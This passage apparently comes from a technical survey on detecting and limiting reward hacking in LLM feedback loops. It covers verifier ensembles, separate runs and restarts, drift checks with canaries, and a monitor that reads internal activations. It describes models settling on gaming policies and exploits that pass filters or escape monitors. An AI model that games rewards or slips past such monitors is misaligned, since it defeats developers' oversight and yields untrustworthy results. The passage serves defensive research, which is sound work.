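*FUSE* (2026) combines several verifiers without labelled data, and criticises simpler rules for not accounting for how verifiers' errors depend on each other. However, agreement alone can't reveal an error all the verifiers share.

A developer can also keep the second scorer out of the loop and use it only to choose the final answer. An exploit then has to score highly with the first scorer to stay in the prompt and with the second to be chosen. But the second scorer can choose only from the answers the loop has produced, which may not include a good one. In the two-policy example, 20 draws include at least one good answer 88% of the time with the careful policy, but only 33% of the time with the gaming policy.

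The best final scorer also depends on the task. In Iyengar's tests on MATH-500, a combined score from many verifiers picked correct answers for 86% to 93% of problems, compared with about 81% when judges selected the answers. On GPQA, the combined score picked correct answers for only about 43% of problems, fewer than a single judge call did.

### Separate histories and restarts

Exploits can't spread between loops that keep separate histories. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate as it repeatedly revised its own solutions, while a majority vote over independent solutions became more accurate.

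Separate histories work best with a filter that is already fairly good. If each of five runs has a 40% chance of settling on the gaming policy, most of them will do so 32% of the time. If each has a 2% chance, the probability falls below one in 10,000. Above 50% per run, a majority vote is more likely to go wrong than a single run. Returning the highest-scoring answer overall, instead of voting, would usually return an exploit at 40% per run, because at least one of the five goes wrong 92% of the time.

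Separate histories require more draws because each needs its own set of kept answers. In the earlier example, collecting one set took 150 draws, so four histories would need 600 for this step alone.

Restarting from the bare prompt on a fixed schedule is much like doing separate runs one after another. Each new run has the same chance of going wrong, but a bad run can't use up the whole compute budget. Restarts help more when they are triggered by evidence of a problem.

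### Checking for drift

Checking answers against true reward is more efficient for detecting bad runs than for removing exploits. If a filter already blocks 90% of exploits, a developer would still have to check about 68% of kept answers, and remove the exploits found, to make the gaming state unstable. Checking three kept answers would reveal at least one exploit 94% of the time in the gaming state, but only 3% of the time in the careful state. Restarting whenever a check finds an exploit would therefore catch most bad runs and interrupt few good ones.

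Making three checks for every question still takes a lot of work. Checking only a sample of questions can show whether the loop drifts in general, but not which unchecked runs went wrong. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) lists methods that need fewer labels to estimate a single score, including active testing, which chooses the most informative cases to label, and tests that stay valid no matter how often someone looks at the results.

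Drift is clearest when the proxy reward keeps rising while independent scores fall. Wahi treats this as a practical sign of over-optimisation, but warns that an evaluation set stops being independent if its results repeatedly influence what the system keeps or when it stops. He therefore recommends a final evaluation set that nobody has used during development.

Wahi also describes *canaries*, test cases with a deliberately wrong reference answer. A system that works honestly should fail them, so a pass suggests that the system has seen hidden labels or that the evaluation is broken. Canaries can miss an exploit that the system uses only on some cases, and a system can also pass one by chance.

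Falling diversity is a weaker sign, because a loop that is working well also concentrates on one kind of answer. It is more worrying if independent scores fall at the same time. A developer can check for both by continuing to draw a few answers from the prompt without earlier answers in it, and comparing their diversity and independent scores with those of the loop's answers.

The share of answers that pass the filter can be a misleading sign of gaming. In the two-policy example without a stricter filter, 11% of answers pass in the careful state and 32% in the gaming state. When the stricter filter blocks 90% of exploits, 10% pass in the careful state and only 5% in the gaming state, so a shift to gaming can lower the pass rate as well as raise it.

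### Detecting reward hacking from internal activations

A monitor could also read the language model's internal activations while it writes. For *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026), Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on different mixtures of ordinary instructions and examples of reward hacking. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activations as a small number of active features, and trained a linear classifier to distinguish the version trained only on hacking from the version trained only on ordinary instructions. The monitor averages the classifier's output over an answer's tokens and the model's last four layers, and flags the answer if the average is at least 0.5.

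They compared the flags with GPT-4o's judgements of the finished answers. For models trained on 5% to 90% hacking examples, which the classifier had not seen, the F1 score ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. F1 combines the share of hacks that the monitor catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and its maximum is 1. The signal was strongest early in the reasoning in Llama but rose towards the end in Qwen, so a monitor that stops answers early would suit some models better than others.

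The classifier learned to distinguish two fine-tuned versions of a model, so it may partly detect traces of the fine-tuning. Wilhelm and colleagues did not test it on a reward feedback loop, where the weights stay fixed and the exploits come from the prompt. GPT-4o's labels can also be wrong.

Even if the monitor worked equally well in a loop, it would probably not catch enough exploits on its own. An F1 score of 0.9 could mean that it catches 90% of exploits, but the two-policy example requires 97%. Using it as a filter would also select for exploits it misses, since those are the ones that would stay in the prompt.
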